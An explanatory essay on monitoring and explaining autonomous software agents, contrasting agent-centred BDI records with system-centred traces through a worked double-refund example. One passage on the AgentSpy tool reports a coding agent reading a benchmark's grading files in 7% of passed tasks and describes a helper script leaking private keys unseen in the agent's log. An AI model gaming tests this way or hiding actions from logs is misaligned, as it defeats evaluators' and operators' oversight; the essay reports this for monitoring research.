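# Explaining what autonomous software agents do in production: monitoring each agent and monitoring the whole system

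## Background: agents, logs and two ways of monitoring them

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, based on what it perceives. Companies run agents that answer customers, issue refunds, edit code and assign trains to platforms. The operator, the person or team responsible for such a system while it runs, has not scripted each action in advance and cannot tell from the source code what the program will do at a given time. When something goes wrong or looks odd, the operator has to find out what the agents did and why.

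Two kinds of record can help explain what agents do in production. One contains each agent's goals, beliefs and plans, either copied from the program or inferred from its behaviour. The other contains the requests, messages, tool calls and side effects across the whole system, whichever agent produced them. The first kind came from artificial intelligence research and the second from the engineering of large web services. Agents built on language models have brought the two together, because people want to ask these agents for their reasons and most of the agents' work consists of calls to ordinary software.

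### Agents and systems of agents

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, define a multi-agent system as several artificial agents and humans acting to achieve shared and individual goals. They warn that the behaviour of the whole system emerges from interactions, and that an observer cannot always infer it by examining the agents one at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, find that multi-agent systems often do better than a single agent on the same task, but are more complex and fail in new ways.

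Two designs for individual agents are common. The older one, belief-desire-intention (BDI), borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. A BDI agent stores beliefs (what it takes to be true, rightly or wrongly), desires or goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. In each cycle, it takes in new events, lists the plans that could respond to them, commits to some, carries out a step, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) set out to connect the theory of such agents to their implementation. The design still underlies much research on symbolic agents, as de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan note in *BDI Agent Architectures*. Rao (1996) observed that working BDI systems tend to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, whereas the theory treats them as operators in a formal logic.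 This difference is convenient for operators of these systems because developers can print the data structures.

A language-model agent may have no such stores. A language model repeatedly chooses the next tool call or message, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out each choice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The harness runs the requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

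Each new prompt in this loop normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so the latest prompt is also a history of the run. When that history approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted. The model's reasoning also comes back as a readable summary with an encrypted block attached. An operator therefore has most, but not all, of the material the agent was working from, and none of it is labelled as a "belief" or "goal".

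### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common tools for producing this data, and its introductory guide, *Observability primer*, divides the data into three kinds.

A log is a series of timestamped messages, such as "refund request received". These messages often lack context on their own. For example, a line may record that a function ran but not which customer's request triggered it. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last minute. A trace is the record of one request as it passes through a system. It consists of spans, which are timed steps, each with a name and descriptive attributes such as the server's address or the response code. The spans form a tree. The root span covers the whole request, and the spans below it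 cover the steps within it. Loading a web page, for example, might produce a root span with spans for a gateway, a backend service and a database below it.

An event log is a time-ordered record of everything that happened inside one agent, for whatever request, while a trace covers one request and may cross many agents and services. Many papers on BDI agents use "execution trace" for an event log, so the two are easy to confuse.

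Agent systems also need fuller traces than web services, where fixed interfaces largely determine what one component can send another. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that these traces must include the inputs and outputs of each step, because a model often generates or interprets that text and may do so differently on the next run. For example, a record that the policy agent replied in 300 milliseconds is of little use without the text of the reply.

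### Monitoring, observability and explanation

Monitoring, in the strict sense, means watching for conditions that someone anticipated. For example, an operator might write a rule that sends an alert when more than 2% of payments fail within five minutes.

Observability is a property of the system being watched. The term comes from control theory, where a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs. Software engineers use the term more loosely. OpenTelemetry defines it as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside, without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems nobody foresaw. If a system emits only an overall failure rate, the operator can set up the alert described above but do little else. With a span for every payment, the operator can also check a week later whether the failures cluster at one bank.

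Observability helps to answer the question "Why is this happening?", as the same primer puts it, but it does not provide an explanation by itself. Woodgate and colleagues treat an explanation as an act of communication in which one party gives another the reasons for some phenomenon. They consider it useful if it is truthful and leaves the recipient less uncertain or better at predicting. Storing ten million spans in a database may make a system observable, but a person or a program still has to pick out the few that matter before anyone has an explanation.

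### What to watch, and in what vocabulary

Agent-centred monitoring organises the record around each agent's goals, beliefs, plans and reasons. System-centred monitoring organises it around events, messages, resources and outcomes across the whole system. In both terms, "monitoring" includes recording as well as raising alarms. Each definition combines two decisions, so the two approaches are not simple opposites. One decision is whether to watch a single agent or the whole system. The other is whether to describe what happens in terms of goals and beliefs or in terms of events.

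The habit of describing single agents by their mental states and whole systems by their patterns of interaction is at least two decades old. *Agent/Group/Roles* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) drew a similar distinction for designing multi-agent systems, which is a different job from monitoring them. It called a design "agent centered" if it used agents' mental states and "organization centered" if it used roles, groups and patterns of interaction. One of its principles keeps beliefs, desires, intentions and goals out of the organisational level. This makes sense for a designer, because a description that assumes nothing about the insides of an organisation's members can fit both an ant colony and a firm. Operators have less reason to keep the habit, because explaining why a team of agents kept working on a cancelled order may well require talking about the team's goal.

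Pulling the two decisions apart gives four combinations. Invented entries from each kind of record might read as follows.

| | Goals and beliefs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The stock agent has the goal of reordering paper and the belief that 40 reams remain | The stock agent read two files, ran a script and contacted one outside host |
| The whole system | Four agents share the goal of closing the monthly accounts; two of its five parts are complete | The request passed through three agents and a database in 4.1 seconds, with one retry |

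JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems, has a version of all four combinations. *Debug tools*, part of its documentation, describes a "mind inspector" that displays an agent's current mental state and can refresh it at every reasoning cycle (one agent, goals and beliefs). A verbosity setting prints only the actions an agent performs and the messages it exchanges (one agent, events). A shared console gathers the log output of all the agents, but without the tree structure of a trace (whole system, events). An organisation inspector displays groups of agents and their "schemes", which break a collective goal into smaller goals for the members to take on (whole system, goals and beliefs).

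Beyond that platform, most BDI work falls in the box for one agent and its goals and beliefs. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) belongs there because it extends a method for BDI agents to answer the question "Why did you do action X?" from their own beliefs and desires.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of monitoring one agent's events. It presents a tool that records the files, commands and network connections of a coding agent and of every program the agent starts. The tool was built to capture actions that are missing from the agent's own log. For example, if the agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log contains only the command that started the script. The tool's records also showed that, among the tasks the agent passed on all three attempts, the agent had read the benchmark's grading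 files in 7% of cases.

The fourth combination explains the whole system in terms of goals and beliefs, though it is not obvious that a system has any. Woodgate and colleagues offer a usable test, based on whether the group forms a joint intention and acts on a shared plan. Some groups, such as a committee, do this, and an observer can explain their behaviour by that intention. Others, such as a classroom of students, are just collections of individuals. Their behaviour has to be explained by the history of causes, and a display of "the group's goal" would show something that does not exist.

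The word "system" can also refer to the operating system. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *AgentSight*, where "system-level" observability means monitoring an agent's processes, files and network traffic at the operating-system level. The term describes where the tool collects data, regardless of how many agents it monitors. They used the tool on single agents and on a team of six coding agents, where it found delays caused by agents competing for the same locked files.

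The same paper sorts existing products, in effect, by the vocabulary of their records. "Intent" tools record prompts and tool choices, and "action" tools record operations such as opening a file. Language-model agents blur this line somewhat. When a model writes "I should check the ledger before paying", the sentence is an event, but it also appears to state a plan. A log can show that the model wrote the sentence and when, but it is much harder to establish whether the sentence describes what actually produced the next action.

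The vocabulary of a log affects what an operator can catch. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles expense claims. The agent reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and pays the claim, and every span in its trace completes successfully. But it has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and a record of steps and status codes would look the same for a correct run.

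### A refund paid twice

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents. A planning agent decides what needs doing, a payment agent calls the bank, and a checking agent looks up whether the money has gone out. The checking agent reads a copy of the shop's ledger, and the shop refreshes this copy from time to time. A customer asks for a refund of £80, and the run goes as follows, with times in seconds from its start.

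| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ledger copy refreshes, for the last time before the events below |
| 3 | The payment agent calls the bank to pay the customer £80 |
| 5 | The bank pays the £80, but no confirmation reaches the payment agent |
| 33 | The payment agent's call times out |
| 35 | The checking agent reads the ledger copy and reports no refund |
| 36 | The planning agent orders the payment again, and the customer ends up with £160 |

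Agent-centred monitoring would give the operator three short records, one for each agent. The payment agent's goal was to pay £80, and it believed that its call to the bank had timed out. The checking agent's goal was to find out whether a refund had gone through, and it believed, from the ledger copy, that none had. The planning agent's goal was to get £80 back to the customer. It believed that no refund had gone out, and it had a plan to order one. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had, but none of the three records includes the figure of £160.

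System-centred monitoring would show the whole run in one view. The trace contains a call to the bank from second 3 to second 33, marked as an error, then a quick, successful read of the ledger copy at second 35, then a second payment. Beside the trace, the record of outcomes lists two payments of £80 against a single request for £80, so the overpayment is obvious. The view doesn't show why the planning agent decided to pay again, and unless somebody recorded the age of the ledger copy, the read at second 35 looks normal.

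## What it means to explain what an agent did

Suppose the shop's operator asks why the planning agent ordered the refund a second time. One answer gives the agent's reasons: it wanted the customer to have £80 and believed no refund had gone out. Another gives causes: a lost confirmation, a timeout and an old copy of the ledger. Both answers are true, but they come from different records and suit different purposes.

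### Reasons and causes

The question "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, credits this distinction to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Asking why planets are spherical can only mean "how come?", because their shape results from physics and has no purpose. Asking why ball bearings are spherical can also mean "what for?", because an engineer chose that shape for a purpose.

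Miller sets out a finer division by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour. People give mere causes for things nobody did on purpose. For intentional acts, they cite reasons, the background to those reasons, or whatever allowed the act to succeed. The double refund has examples of all four kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | In the double refund |
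|---|---|---|
| Reason | The goals and beliefs in light of which the agent acted | The planning agent wanted the customer to have £80 and believed that no refund had gone out |
| Causal history of reasons | Background that led to those goals and beliefs | The ledger copy last refreshed before the first payment |
| Enabling factor | Whatever let the act succeed | The bank accepted a second payment for the same request |
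| Mere cause | Whatever produced an event nobody intended | The bank's confirmation never arrived |

An agent-centred record supplies the top row, but the other rows require a record of the whole system. The obvious repairs also involve the lower rows. The shop could label every reading of the ledger copy with its age, or have the bank reject duplicates.

A reason can also be a cause. If a different belief would have led the agent to act differently, the belief was a cause of the act. On Malle's account, a reason explanation is distinctive because it presents the act as sensible from the agent's own point of view. This assumes that the agent has a point of view, or something that functions as one.

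### The case for talking about goals and beliefs

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, carry Malle's findings over to software. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. People understand action through reasons, which consist of goals and beliefs.
2. Software agents act on internal states that play the part of goals and beliefs.
3. So a report of those states explains what an agent did.

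Psychologists have good evidence that people explain behavior in terms of purposes and preferences, even when the behavior is a machine's. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, collected more than 1,300 explanations of cars' behavior in 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated explanations that gave a purpose well above those that described what would have happened otherwise, whether a person or a machine was driving. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of how someone chose where to get coffee. Participants mostly ranked the explanations that mentioned preferences among the options higher.

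Step 1 holds for too many things to show which of them have goals. People will explain a thermostat, a BDI agent and a language-model agent in terms of what each one "wants", but they do the same for triangles. These experiments also measured which explanations people like. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Hase and Bansal in which users' opinions of an explanation did not match how much it helped them.

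### Whether agents have goals and beliefs

Step 2 needs a test for whether something has such states. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) proposes one based on prediction. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up (the physical stance) or from what its maker designed it to do (the design stance). A third strategy, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires given its purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that a thing really does have beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

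Saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the world and wants to stay there predicts nothing that the observer did not already know. Dennett gives this reply to the obvious objection that, on this account, anything could be said to have beliefs.

The thermostat is a harder case. Saying that it switches off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough does help predict what it will do. But the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if connected to different parts, so very little makes its state a belief about heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that spots shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device fits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room.

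Dennett argues that someone who could predict a system's behavior from physics alone would still miss something real by ignoring its beliefs. Engineers may object that a thermostat's beliefs are only a crutch for people who don't know the wiring. Dennett considers an extreme version of this objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every movement of a human body from physics. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, the planning agent could have worded its second order in many ways, and a complete record of the wording it used would not show that the same goal and belief could have produced any of them.

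John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was more willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), he held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct if done conservatively. Doing so is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for machines whose structure people understand poorly.

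A BDI agent meets step 2 almost by construction, because its program looks up stored beliefs and goals when it chooses a plan. But Dennett's point about the thermostat still applies to the labels on those beliefs and goals. A developer may name a stored value "no refund sent" when it records only that the ledger copy showed no refund. On the day of the double refund, the copy showed no refund even though one had been sent.

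Opinions differ on whether language-model agents have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical theories allow it, partly because these agents store plans and observations as English sentences that guide what they do. It grants that a theory requiring human-like internal workings might exclude them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) considers it fairly clear that language models lack beliefs and desires in the human sense, but finds the BDI vocabulary valuable for structuring agents built on them.

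Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a version of Dennett's criterion. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability in answer to some questions and a decision or a bet in answer to others. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. It accounted for much less in weaker models.

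This is good evidence that capable models act as if they hold beliefs, at least about single yes-or-no facts. A coding agent making hundreds of tool calls is a much more complicated case. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief shifts as a model reasons, so a belief measured at the start of a run may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

### From states to explanations

Even if an agent has goals and beliefs, reporting them explains an action only if the report is accurate and those goals and beliefs produced the action. Saying that a thermostat "believed the room was cold" is accurate but adds nothing to "the sensor read 18°C and the threshold was 20°C". Sado and colleagues call explanation straightforward for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because a log keeps the agent's earlier mental states and a program can select from them.

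A language-model agent has no such store to copy from, so the report has to come from the agent's own text or from an observer's inference, and either may be wrong. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, doubts that explanations by purpose can be reliable here, because training teaches these models to predict the next piece of text but doesn't teach them what language means. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this doubt somewhat, because beliefs still predicted behaviour despite this training. They don't remove it, since a number that predicts a model's answers need not correspond to anything that caused them.

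### Faithful and merely intelligible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" each answer by highlighting words in its input, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the process would not have needed the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough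 to be useful leaves something out.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more exact definition for the reasoning that language models write out. Suppose the planning agent writes, "The ledger shows no refund, so I will order the payment again." Their conditions would apply as follows:

- Causal relevance: replacing the statement about the ledger with its opposite would change what the agent does.
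- Causal dependence: the order really results from this reasoning, and not from, say, an instruction to close every request within a minute.
- Completeness: the text leaves out no critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. After a failure, an operator needs an accurate account of bad reasoning, so it seems better to leave soundness out.

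*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. But an explanation can predict behaviour without identifying its cause, which an operator needs to know to change that behaviour. For example, "It pays twice whenever the bank's network is busy" might predict every double refund, even though the planning agent has no information about the network.

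A faithful explanation must also be understandable to its audience. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a navigation system that routes a car off the motorway and back on at the next junction. An engineer could find the reason, an accident on the skipped stretch, in the log of incoming traffic messages, but an average driver could not and would be better served by a symbol on the map. Under the paper's definition, something is an explanation only relative to a group of people whom it enables to understand the behaviour. Miller similarly argues that displaying a chain of causes is not in itself an explanation.

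### Explanation and justification

A justification shows that a decision was good, but doesn't necessarily describe how it was reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and superstitiously believes that this will destroy them. His reasons explain the act without justifying it. Conversely, "The claim met the refund policy" may justify a payment by an agent that never consulted the policy.

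Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses the distinction to defend explanations that don't match a system's computation. People often want an explanation to judge whether a decision was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs is often enough for this, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. Courts already work this way. People can assess the explanation "the judge believed the offender was remorseful" without knowing anything about the judge's brain.

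The requirement that an explanation track behaviour is important. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case of all. Zerilli's defence also covers only justification. He treats controlling and improving a system as separate aims, and these are a large part of an operator's job.

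### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either. Lipton's rule, which the paper quotes, is that the answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

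In the refund example, suppose we ask why the planning agent paid again rather than waited. "Because the checking agent reported no refund" is a better answer than "because the call timed out", if a report of "not known yet" would have made the agent wait. The timeout fails as an answer under the rule because the call would have timed out in either case. Contrastive answers are also shorter than full ones because they can leave out everything the two cases share.

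Miller cites a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes three contrasts. A question may compare what one thing did with what it might have done, one thing with another, or one thing at two different times. A trace works well for comparing two things or two times. Comparing the faulty refund with a normal one would immediately show the missing confirmation. But there is no trace of the planning agent waiting, because it never waited. To explain why it didn't, someone has to know what options the agent had and what would have changed its choice. The software that produces such explanations relies on agents with explicitly stored plans.

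Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil, an alternative to what happened. Some questions come from curiosity about how an event fits into the world, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes.

### Where the observer stands

Woodgate and colleagues redefine transparency, interpretability and explainability for systems in which the observer may itself be an agent. Something is transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can see the relevant information about it. It is interpretable to the extent that this information reduces the observer's uncertainty or improves the observer's predictions. Explainability rests on their account of explanation as communication. All three depend on the observer as well as the system. The bank's record of payments was not transparent to the checking agent, which saw only the shop's ledger copy. The copy was readable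 but useless for finding out about payments made in the previous 35 seconds.

They then list four dimensions along which the requirements vary. One is the observer's standpoint, which covers whether the observer looks at the whole system or at interactions within it, and whether they look from inside or outside. The others are the mechanisms at work in the system, whether the parties are individuals or groups, and whether the question concerns the past, present or future.

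The standpoint matters because observers inside a system act on what they see. Woodgate and colleagues cite a finding by Arnott and colleagues that telling every driver in a queue about an extra road can make the delay worse for everyone. Giving all three refund agents access to the full trace might prevent double payments, but it would also change the behaviour the operator is trying to explain. An operator who reads the trace after the run does not change what the agents did.

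These definitions come from a literature review, not from experiments, but they suggest a measurement. Researchers could compare the conclusions that recipients draw with and without an explanation, much as the predictive test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does.

### Three questions about one refund

Woodgate and colleagues also distinguish four human audiences: people who apply a system's decisions, people affected by those decisions, regulators, and system builders. They count both developers and deployers as builders, but the double refund seems to be a reason to treat the two as separate audiences.

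The developer asks, "Why does the planning agent order another payment when the outcome of the last one is unknown, instead of waiting?" The question covers every run in which a call times out. The answer depends on when the agent chooses to pay, so the developer needs an account of its goals, beliefs and available plans that is faithful enough to act on.

The operator asks, "Why did this refund go out twice when the others today went out once, and is it about to happen again?" The operator is comparing this refund with a normal run, and the useful answer is that a lost confirmation coincided with an old ledger copy. To find that answer, the operator needs the trace and the age of the copy. The planning agent's reasons would only help rule out a fault in its logic.

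The customer asks, "Why do I have £160 when you owed me £80, and what happens now?" The customer is partly asking for a justification, and no account of how the agents worked will show that the customer was entitled to the extra money. For the rest of the question, "our system thought you had not been paid" is probably enough, because it describes a belief, is short, and fits the records.

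## Agents that store their goals and beliefs explicitly

A developer can log every choice that a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes, together with the stored beliefs and goals it used. Much of the research on explaining such agents uses AgentSpeak, a programming language for them, and Jason, a platform that runs an extended version of that language. An AgentSpeak program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger (the event it responds to), a context (the conditions that must hold) and a body (the steps to carry out).

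The checking agent from the refund example needs only two plans when written this way. Suppose it reads the shop's copy of the ledger whenever it starts work on a request, and holds one belief for each refund listed there.

| Plan | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report paid | A new goal to check a refund | The agent believes that the copy lists the refund | Tell the planning agent "refund sent" |
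| Report unpaid | A new goal to check a refund | The agent does not believe that the copy lists the refund | Tell the planning agent "no refund" |

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Jason repeats a fixed cycle of steps. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) extended Jason with a logger that records this cycle without requiring changes to the agent's plans. At second 35 of the double refund, the cycle and the log would look like this.

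| Step | What the checking agent does | What the logger records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads the ledger copy and updates its beliefs | Each new percept and each belief added or removed, with its source; nothing about this refund |
| Event | Takes the planning agent's request from its mailbox and adopts the goal of checking the refund | The message and its sender; the new goal, marked "pending" |
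| Matching plans | Collects the plans whose trigger fits the goal, which here means both | No separate entry |
| Context check | Rejects "report paid" and accepts "report unpaid" | The available plans, with their contexts and bodies, and the plan selected |
| Intention | Commits to "report unpaid" | The intention's number, state and current step |
| Action | Sends "no refund" to the planning agent | The message and its recipient; then the removal of the intention and the goal, marked "achieved" |

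If several plans pass the context check, Jason chooses the one that appears first in the program, as Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues note in *AgentSpeaX*. When an action takes a long time, the agent can set that intention aside and work on another, and the log records the reason for the wait. The log also records the error if an action fails.

The deciding condition at second 35 was that a belief was missing. AgentSpeak's "not" tests only whether a belief is missing, so this program treats having no record of a refund the same as there having been no refund. The log also has no entry for a belief that never existed. In Yan and colleagues' sample logs, the list of available plans contains only those that passed the context check, so anyone investigating why the agent rejected a plan needs the program as well as the log.

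### From log entries to explanations

Few people outside the development team could read such a log. Yan and colleagues therefore turn it into narratives at three levels, with each narrative giving a sequence of events in sentences. The implementation level uses Jason's own terms and serves developers. The design level describes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, for people who know the architecture but not the code. The domain level uses the customer's terms. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer, refuses once its owner has reached a daily limit, and orders more when the fridge is empty. At the domain level, its narrative might include "The robot refused to deliver the beer".

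A mapping function links each event to the events one level down that justify it. For example, the design-level event "new intention" requires "plan selected" followed by "intention created" in the log, though other entries may come between them. An explanation function links an event to earlier events at the same level that caused it. At the implementation level, it returns the most recent "goal created" entry with the same intention number. At the design level, the creation of an intention explains an action, and the adoption of a goal explains the intention. A failed action explains a failed intention, which explains a failed goal. Applying the function repeatedly gives a chain that ends at a new goal or belief, which has no further explanation but is labelled with its source.

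Yan and colleagues require the design and implementation levels to agree. If one design-level event explains another, the log entries behind the first must explain the log entries behind the second. Their example functions don't strictly meet this requirement. At the design level, an intention explains an action. That intention is derived from the log entries "plan selected" and "intention created", but the implementation-level function returns only "goal created". A developer and a designer who ask about the same action will therefore get different first answers, although both chains of explanation lead back to the same goal.

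The prototype covers the implementation and design levels. It reads saved logs after a run has finished and shows the narratives on a web page, where users can filter events and ask for an explanation of any event. The domain level has only been outlined, because someone must specify which events matter to customers, how those events cause one another, and which patterns of design-level events they correspond to.

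Here is the design-level explanation for the checking agent, worked by hand. The question is why it told the planning agent "no refund".

1. The agent sent "no refund" as part of intention 8.
2. It created intention 8 to achieve the goal of checking the refund, using the plan "report unpaid".
3. It adopted that goal because of a message from the planning agent.

Every line is true, but the chain omits the most useful fact, that the agent had no belief that the copy listed the refund. The prototype's explanation function links actions to intentions and goals but not to beliefs. The formal framework allows beliefs too, so this looks easy to fix. Until it is fixed, an operator would have to switch to the implementation level and read the context of the selected plan before anyone could write the domain-level answer: "The checking agent reported no refund because the ledger copy listed none."

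### Asking why, and arguing about it

Yan and colleagues' tool explains why something happened, but not why something else didn't. The second question is harder because an action can be ruled out at several points in the reasoning cycle, each requiring a different repair. The agent may never have had the goal, its library may contain no plan with that action, the plan's context condition may have been false, or the agent may have chosen another plan whose condition was also true.

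*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) handles both questions by treating an explanation as a search for disagreement. The two parties, typically a human and the agent, each have their own version of the run. These versions may differ on what the agent perceived, what it believed, which plans it has and in what order of priority, which plan it chose, or what it did. The dialogue starts when one party asks why the agent did or didn't do something at a given time. The other party names a plan in reply. The questioner can accept this, ask why the agent chose that plan, propose a different plan, or object that no such plan exists. Questions about a plan lead to beliefs, and questions about a belief lead either to an earlier plan or to a percept, which is something the agent sensed.

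Suppose the shop's operator assumes that the ledger copy updates instantly. The operator asks why the agent reported "no refund", and the agent names the plan "report unpaid". The operator asks why it chose that plan, and the agent replies that it had no belief that the copy listed the refund. The operator asks why not, and the agent replies that it never perceived the refund there. The dialogue stops at this point because percepts come from outside the agent, but it has revealed the operator's mistake, which was to expect an input that never arrived.

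Dennis and Oren prove that if each party's picture of the other is accurate when the dialogue starts, it stays accurate throughout. They formalise the dialogue for a very simple language in which goals are a kind of belief, and they expect that presenting it clearly for a full language such as Jason will take considerable work. The method suits people who can't say in advance what puzzles them, and it lets them skip what they already accept. It can be slow, however. Davies and Esfandiari object in *Ex-Plan* that a user may have to work back through a long chain of questions to reach the decisive fact.

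### Explaining choices by what the agent values

An agent's beliefs and goals often don't explain why it chose one plan over others that would also have worked. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, addresses this by adding "valuings", which are preferences among options. Its method uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. A goal may require all of its branches or only one.

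In their example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The office has decent free coffee, but only when a colleague called Ann is in. The shop has good coffee that costs money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. To explain the first of these actions, the method collects three kinds of factor:

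- Desires: the goals above the action in the tree, leaving out those that merely offer a choice.
- Beliefs: the conditions that made the action possible, and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches.
- Valuings: for each branch that was open but not taken, a preference for the branch the agent took.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* gives a six-part answer to the question "why did you get your own card?" The agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, believed a staff card was available, believed Ann was out, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

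The valuings are the most interesting part of this answer but also the least well supported. In the basic method, the evidence that the agent preferred the kitchen is that it went there when the shop was also an option. This adds little unless the developer has also recorded, as the method allows, how each option affects things the agent values, such as money or quality. The problem is worse in Jason, where the agent may have chosen a plan only because a programmer listed it first. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore produce valuings for Jason agents only when further information about preferences is available.

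### Three contrastive methods

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses the question "why X and not Y?" to filter the factors given by the method just described. It removes every goal and condition above both X and Y in the tree, but keeps the point where their branches split, because that is where the agent chose between them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about X found nothing odd before it. When asked why it got its own card and not a colleague's, the coffee agent now gives two factors instead of six: it had its own card, and it preferred using that one. If the user names no alternative, the method works out the possible ones and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them.

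The paper measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using the actions in 1,000 randomly generated trees of at least 20 nodes. The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once full explanations grew beyond about ten factors.

Ex-Plan works directly on AgentSpeak plans and a log, without a separate tree. Given an action that happened and an alternative that didn't, Davies and Esfandiari proceed in four steps:

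1. Find the real plan. Follow the action's link to its plan or, if the log has no such link, search backwards for the latest plan selection with the same intention number.
2. Find the foil plan. List every plan whose body contains the alternative action. If there are several, take the one whose preconditions (its trigger and context) most resemble those of the real plan. One measure of resemblance is the number of preconditions the two plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.
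3. Subtract. Keep the preconditions of the foil plan that the real plan lacks. In symbols, Δ = Pre(foil plan) − Pre(real plan).
4. Find the turning points. For each condition in Δ, search backwards from the moment the agent selected the real plan for the last event that changed the condition and left it unsatisfied.

They test it on a version of the beer robot, asking why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Only one plan contains the action of getting a beer. Unlike the ordering plan, that plan requires that the robot isn't already holding a beer and that the fridge contains one. (The paper's walk-through lists only the second condition.) No event in the log broke the first condition. The second failed when the robot reached the fridge and dropped its belief that beer was available. Ex-Plan returns that event, along with the selection of the ordering plan and the order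 itself.

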